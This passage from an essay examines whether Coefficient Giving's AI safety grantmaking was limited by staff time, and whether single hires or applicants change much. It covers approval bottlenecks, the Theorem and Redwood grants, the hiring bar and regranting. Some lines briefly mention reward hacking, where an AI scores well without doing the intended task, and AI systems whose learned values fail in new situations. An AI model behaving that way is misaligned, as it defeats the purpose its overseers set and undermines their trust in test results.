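Each grant takes time from the person who investigates it and the people who approve it. If investigators can finish ten grants a month and leaders can review only six, hiring another investigator only increases the number of grants waiting for review. The simple form of the argument doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of staff time, but the team's advertisements were mostly for investigators.

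Approvers also seem to have been scarce. The governance grantmaker complained that senior staff were overstretched. Cotra told 80,000 Hours that after Karnofsky, her manager, left, the remaining leaders were stretched more thinly and knew less about AI. She wanted someone to argue with her about her strategy, but the leaders instead let her pursue it despite having some doubts.

Cotra's interview also shows that her spending depended on how much effort she put into each grant. She approved renewals and grants to some familiar applicants fairly quickly, relying on signs such as a good research record. For her main project, she wanted to understand and defend the technical case herself. From late 2023 she ran a very detailed request for proposals for tests of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own), which led to about $25 million in grants. A companion request for other evidence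 of AI's effects on the world added $2 million to $3 million. She was fairly happy with the results, but conceded that a sceptic could say she might have put in much less effort and funded twice as much across ten areas.

That is the same doubling she had predicted from extra staff in 2023, but without the extra staff. She also thought she might have got through the grants for agent tests faster alone than with the colleagues who helped part-time, because she was a perfectionist and struggled to manage them. New grantmakers take up the existing ones' time before they save any, and this affects a team with one experienced person most.

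### The faster approvals of 2026

In spring 2026 Coefficient Giving ran a project to speed up its grantmaking, and described the results that September in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. A typical grant now needed active approval from only one person besides its main investigator. Investigations were shorter, and staff had cut steps that caused delays, especially for grants clearly above the bar. In one case, Coefficient Giving approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. The grant was for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who was setting up an institute to bring leading mathematicians into AI safety.

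Meanwhile, commitments across technical safety, security and fieldbuilding rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and were on course to pass $1 billion in 2026. Commitments in August 2026 alone were $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. These totals cover much more than the Technical AI Safety team's spending. If the 2025 total includes the team's $157 million, the team accounted for a little under half of it.

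Staff numbers can't have grown nearly as fast as spending. The technical team's known hires would have taken it from six people to about ten by mid-2026, and Berger had planned for about 70 new staff across the organisation, which had nearly 150 at the end of 2024. Each grantmaker must therefore have been awarding much more money. Coefficient Giving says its changes to the grantmaking process allow each grantmaker to do much more, which implies the old process had been limiting them.

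Larger grants also explain much of the increase. Mendel and MacDermott recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which is more than the technical team gave in all of 2024. A $160 million grant to a new alignment research organisation called Resolution was slightly larger than the team's total for 2025. A grantmaker can spend weeks on a grant of that size and still award far more money per hour of work than one who funds dozens of academics.

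Coefficient Giving introduced the faster process, the larger grants and the new staff together, so it is impossible to calculate how much of the old limit was due to procedure. But the increase is hard to reconcile with the idea that spending could not rise much without more grantmakers. Coefficient Giving still names staff time as the main limit on its impact, which is easier to defend than the claim about spending. In March, Berger had described a choice between giving more to existing grantees and helping to start new ones, which takes far more work per dollar at first but can bring benefits later. He had warned that AI giving might not rise dramatically in 2026 if the team favoured new organisations.

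Faster grantmaking can also waste money. If a lighter check lets through one worthless $10 million grant, the loss is the same as from missing fifty of the $200,000 mistakes in the 2023 footnote. The time saved may have produced enough good grants to outweigh many such losses, but it will take years to find out.

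## The argument that one more applicant would change the outcome

In October 2023 Joshua Blake, a reader of Open Philanthropy's question-and-answer thread, asked why anyone should expect to make much difference by taking one of the advertised jobs. Blake reasoned that the jobs would attract many people with similar values, so the top applicants would be about equally good and the runner-up could do the work nearly as well.

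Staff disagreed, both in the thread and in later recruitment posts. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Few applicants clear the hiring bar (the standard for an offer, which applies even if the job otherwise stays empty).
2. When one of those few declines an offer or never applies, the team usually hires one person fewer.
3. With one grantmaker fewer, the team makes fewer grants.
4. So a single qualified person's decision moves a lot of money. Mendel put it at tens of millions of dollars.

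This argument holds only if staff time limits spending and good candidates are scarce, and either could be true without the other. Suppose a badly understaffed team had twenty excellent candidates for three jobs. Hiring would raise its spending, but any one candidate could decline without changing much. Or suppose only one candidate was good enough to hire, but senior staff had no time to approve more grants. If that person declined, the job would stay empty, but spending would hardly change.

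### How scarce good candidates were

Eli Rose, a grantmaker on the capacity-building team, told Blake that in his past hiring rounds the team would often have hired nobody without the top one to three candidates. Some rounds had ended with no hire. Muehlhauser had run about four rounds and thought that without the top few applicants he would have hired no one, or significantly fewer people.

Neither of them hired for the technical team, but Mendel was himself hired onto it. In *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking at Coefficient Giving*, he recalled that when Open Philanthropy made him an offer, it told him it had no other candidate left to make one to. This is good evidence that the job would have stayed empty for a while if he had declined. A new search might have filled it some months later, in which case his acceptance meant the job was filled sooner.

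Three weeks into the 2023 round, the technical team had 53 applicants for its four jobs, and the governance team had about twice as many. Cotra gave similar figures a few days later, and she and Rose expected more applications near the deadline. Rose thought the technical jobs would draw far fewer applicants than similar research jobs at AI companies, partly because the funder paid less and was less familiar to technical people. Mendel said in 2025 that most people who could succeed in research want to stay in it, and that those who know the field well are usually settled. Some strong researchers applied but lacked other qualities a grantmaker needs.

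Even so, 53 people for four jobs is about 13 for each, so the team had plenty of people who wanted the job but too few it wanted to hire. The contrast was sharper in the division's spring 2026 round, which did not include the technical team. Muehlhauser wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* that Coefficient Giving had extended the deadline because too few people had applied. Coefficient Giving later told rejected applicants that it had received more than 1,500 applications for the round, which had advertised ten or more jobs. A commenter who posted the email took it as proof that the shortage was imaginary, but most of the 1,500 may have been well below the bar. Still, with that many applications, one more would by itself have changed very little.

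Mendel invited applicants to say on the form if they were applying only because they might be hard to replace. The team would then tell them if it found more qualified people than it could hire. A recruiter who was exaggerating how much one more applicant mattered would have had little reason to offer this.

### What one hire changes

Muehlhauser estimated that a new AI grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. Coefficient Giving gave a lower figure in its spring advertisement, an average of at least $10 million a year per grantmaker, though it said many moved far more.

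These amounts overstate the difference that a hire makes, because colleagues would have made some of the same grants and other funders would have paid for some of the projects. Part of the loss is only delay, since the funder can spend the money a year later, but delay can end a project. *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, an organisation that Coefficient Giving largely funds, includes an example from the governance grantmaker Catherine Brewer. She described a grant to two researchers who were leaving a major lab to start an organisation. Both had other offers, and she thought the grant would probably not have happened if her team had been slower or had fewer staff.

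Mendel's main example was a company called Theorem. In late 2024, around the time Mendel joined, Jason Gross asked him for $10,000 for computing power to run an experiment. Gross had worked on formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that software does exactly what its specification requires. Mendel talked to him several times and encouraged him to plan something bigger. After more conversations with Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, a machine learning engineer, Mendel gave them $1 million to try to found something ambitious in the field. He hoped that verified software would be harder to attack, and that verification would help against reward hacking, where an AI system scores well on a task without doing what its designers intended.

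Gross and Agrawal founded Theorem, which entered the startup program Y Combinator in spring 2025. In January 2026 it raised $6 million in a round led by Khosla Ventures, according to VentureBeat's *Theorem wants to stop AI written bugs before they ship*. It had four employees at the time.

The founders told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without his grant. They know their own plans best, but they also have reason to be generous about an early backer. Gross already had a doctorate from MIT and had helped write verified cryptography that is now in wide use, so he might have started a similar company later. But he had asked for $10,000, and a funder that only accepted or rejected applications probably would not have turned that request into a company. Even if the grant led to the company, raising venture capital is weak evidence that the company reduces the risk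 from AI.

In a less dramatic case, Hazell, while at Coefficient Giving, suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group, start a fellowship in practical policy skills. According to 80,000 Hours, the institute had already considered one, and his advice and grant led it to go ahead.

Nadeau wrote in a comment under Mendel's post that, without Mendel, the team would have made fewer and less valuable grants in interpretability and theory, because Nadeau knew those areas much less well. Mendel had written better descriptions of the research the team wanted, which brought in better proposals, and had come up with projects that Nadeau would not have thought of or had time for. Mendel could also evaluate proposals faster and was more comfortable defending them to colleagues, so the team funded a wider variety of work. He was also better at telling good proposals from bad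 ones. Nadeau thought the team was probably neglecting other areas of similar size for lack of someone like Mendel.

This account is more useful than the Theorem story for judging what a hire adds, because Nadeau compared Mendel's work with what he would have done himself. Without Mendel, Nadeau would still have funded some interpretability and theory, so Mendel's contribution is the difference between the two sets of grants, not all the money Mendel moved. The account applies best to specialists, because a generalist who knew the same areas as Nadeau would have added hours but not much new knowledge.

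Both men were recruiting when they gave these examples, so they naturally picked good ones. The Theorem case alone probably refutes the idea that grantmakers only affect borderline decisions. But to learn what an average hire achieves, someone would have to look at every applicant whom a grantmaker encouraged to think bigger, including those who then failed. Hazell said that many of the most impressive successes he knew of were too sensitive to describe, and suggested that doubtful readers ask grantmakers in private.

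Aaron Scher made a related complaint in the comments on Muehlhauser's appeal. Scher thought Coefficient Giving had plenty of money but few strong applicants for grants, so new grantmakers would be valuable mainly if they could create good projects. Scher expected this to be very hard and had not seen evidence to justify confidence that they could do it.

### Why not lower the bar?

Robi Rahman asked Muehlhauser why Coefficient Giving didn't hire the next-best candidate, given how much is lost when a job stays empty. Muehlhauser replied that it sometimes did, but that hiring rounds often ended with too few people above the bar, as far as staff could tell from a limited assessment. He said there were several reasons for keeping the bar high and gave one, that managers' time is scarce too. Another commenter doubted that this could justify leaving millions of dollars unspent, and Rahman said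 that in that case the funder should hire more managers.

Hazell had given a fuller explanation a month earlier. A manager can check a new researcher's paper before anyone relies on it, but a grantmaker's judgment about a person or a plan is harder to review quickly, and a mistake can do more harm. Funders are therefore slow to hire and to give new staff full authority. He thought this caution was reasonable, but said Coefficient Giving had "probably just straight up made mistakes" by hiring too slowly.

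Others on the staff also had doubts about the hiring bar. In 2023, Rose tentatively guessed that it had been somewhat too high. He thought uncertainty about strategy had pushed it up, because a team that doesn't know what it will be doing next year wants people who can do many things. Mendel expected the bar to be slightly lower in the 2025 round. He thought lowering it a lot would do diffuse long-term damage, which he didn't specify, but conceded that the team might be making the wrong trade-off.

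Defending the bar is hard to reconcile with saying that every hire is enormously valuable. If the bar is in the right place, someone who only just clears it should be worth slightly more than the management time and mistakes that come with them, so losing that person would matter little. If instead even the weakest acceptable candidate would do tens of millions of dollars' worth of good, people somewhat below the bar are probably worth hiring too. Both claims can hold only if candidates get much worse just below the cutoff. Rose's experience suggests that this sometimes happens, but he was describing quality as Open Philanthropy judged it, and a brief assessment will be wrong about some people.

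None of this matters much for a candidate with an offer. The candidate can't change the funder's hiring bar, and if they decline, the job may well stay empty even if it should be filled.

### Whether the appeals mislead applicants

Scott Alexander said that he no longer urged suitable friends to answer posts like Muehlhauser's. He had seen organisations plead for applicants, then reject all of the thousands of very smart people who applied. His complaint about seniority came from an April 2026 exchange in which Hazell told him that Coefficient Giving had little trouble getting bright young people to apply, but had a much greater shortage of people who could manage others and build teams.

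The four graduates on Muehlhauser's team show that Hazell was describing a shortage, not a requirement. But all four came from Harvard or Oxford, so their example is less encouraging to graduates of other universities. Four people are too few to show that the funder preferred those two universities, and it may simply have found its strongest young applicants there. Still, a reader who learned only that the jobs suited new graduates would probably have overestimated their chances.

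Muehlhauser and Mendel described what happens when someone turns down an offer, but most of their readers would never get one. Someone with a 1% chance of an offer should count only a hundredth of the promised effect, though that might still justify a few hours on an application. Coefficient Giving also encouraged people to apply if they were unsure whether they qualified. That makes sense for an employer looking for rare talent, because it gains from a wide search while the applicants do most of the work.

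### Whether the funder draws people from better jobs

A hire who is hard to replace at Open Philanthropy may have been just as hard to replace in their last job. The reader who had compared it to Harvard added in the Open Philanthropy thread that leaders of other organisations had complained of losing their best candidates to it. Philip Zealley, a recruiter there, replied that he couldn't easily compare its jobs with everything else an applicant might do. A governance grantmaker agreed that it recruited more easily than many organisations, though perhaps less easily than the leading AI companies. He thought its hires had a rare combination of traits and contributed much more than whoever else it could have found. That supports the case for filling every job, but it also means other employers may lose more when they miss out on these people.

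Nadeau thought Mendel had obviously done far more for interpretability and theory as a grantmaker than he would have as a researcher, because he had funded dozens of projects, many by people who would not otherwise have worked on AI safety. If he is right about those people, this is a strong reply, because the loss of one researcher is small by comparison.

Marcus Abramovitch questioned whether the field needed more grantmakers. He roughly estimated that 1,400 people worked on AI safety and 50 were full-time grantmakers, which meant only 28 workers for each grantmaker, and many of those workers were at companies that needed no grants. He suggested that some grantmakers should do safety work themselves. A Coefficient Giving grantmaker answered that 1,400 was probably too low, and that it was better to count everyone who could work in the field if funded. Abramovitch was unconvinced, because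 by that measure almost any number of grantmakers would look too small.

### Candidates who see the problem differently

In a comment on *New roles on my team*, an independent alignment researcher described feeling "helplessness at the idea of applying". The commenter shared the outlook of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, and of the researcher John Wentworth, but did not expect Open Philanthropy's leaders to share it.

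The main disagreement was over whether "capabilities generalize farther than alignment". The researcher thought that almost any data about the world helps an AI system learn how the world works, so training tends to produce broad competence. Human values, in this view, are more arbitrary, and training teaches only rough substitutes for them, which may fail once a capable system acts in new situations. If so, good behaviour in limited tests would be poor evidence of safety. The researcher also worried that a hiring process that rewarded clear, careful communication would pass over people with good intuitions that were hard to put into words.

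Staff in the question-and-answer thread gave some grounds for optimism. The governance grantmaker said senior staff had strong opinions in some areas but did change their minds, and that strategy was changing so fast that a new hire could shape it. A newer colleague said Muehlhauser had welcomed his disagreement even before he had a job offer. But Muehlhauser said someone who rejected most of the governance team's approach and couldn't argue persuasively for another might be a poor fit. The technical team may have been more open in 2023, when it had little settled strategy, but any grant would still have needed approval from people who saw the problem differently from the new hire.

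Two years later, a critic who had held three calls with Coefficient Giving commented on Mendel's post. The critic thought that the funder could support work on the hard parts of alignment but mostly didn't, because most of its grantmakers, with Mendel a partial exception, lacked the necessary technical understanding. Most people who talked to the grantmakers wanted money for something specific, which made it harder to discuss ideas frankly. Many people who had that technical understanding were bad at describing the mainstream view in terms its supporters would accept, so grantmakers probably took them less seriously.

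The critic guessed that a single grantmaker with deep understanding and the confidence to disagree might roughly double the amount of well-directed money. This is a bolder claim about one hire than Nadeau's, and the critic was not recruiting. But the claim is about a very unusual candidate, and the people whose understanding the critic doubted would be judging that candidate.

### Letting outside experts make grants

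The critic had sent Coefficient Giving a list of about ten suitable people. Many did not want to leave research entirely but were interested in regranting, in which a funder gives trusted outsiders a budget to make grants part-time. Manifund, a funding platform, already runs such a program and publishes each grant with the regrantor's reasons, so regrantors build a public record.

Regranting would get around the reluctance that Mendel described. *What's wrong with grantmaking?* makes a similar point about people with good strategic judgment, who tend to have important jobs already and rarely want to leave them. Regranting would also make each full-time candidate matter less to the outcome, because some grants in a neglected area could go ahead while the job stayed empty.

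In the comments on Muehlhauser's appeal, Peter Slattery proposed a version for less experienced people. They would start with very small grants or part-time work, and those who did well would get larger budgets and perhaps a permanent job. Coefficient Giving could direct applicants who narrowly missed the bar to this route, and would learn more about them than it could from a work test.

Part-time regrantors would be less suited to active grantmaking, because a researcher can judge a colleague's proposal in an evening but can't easily spend months looking for a founder. Researchers who fund their own field will also often know the applicants, so the funder would need firm rules on conflicts of interest. Another commenter noted that legal and administrative costs rise with the number of grants, even when the grants are small.

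The technical team's fellowship with MATS is closer to Slattery's idea than to the critic's. Fellows meet their mentor at least once a week, so the team can see how they work before it considers hiring them. But the fellowship takes up the time of the same few grantmakers, and it does little for an established researcher who would make grants one day a week but won't leave the lab.
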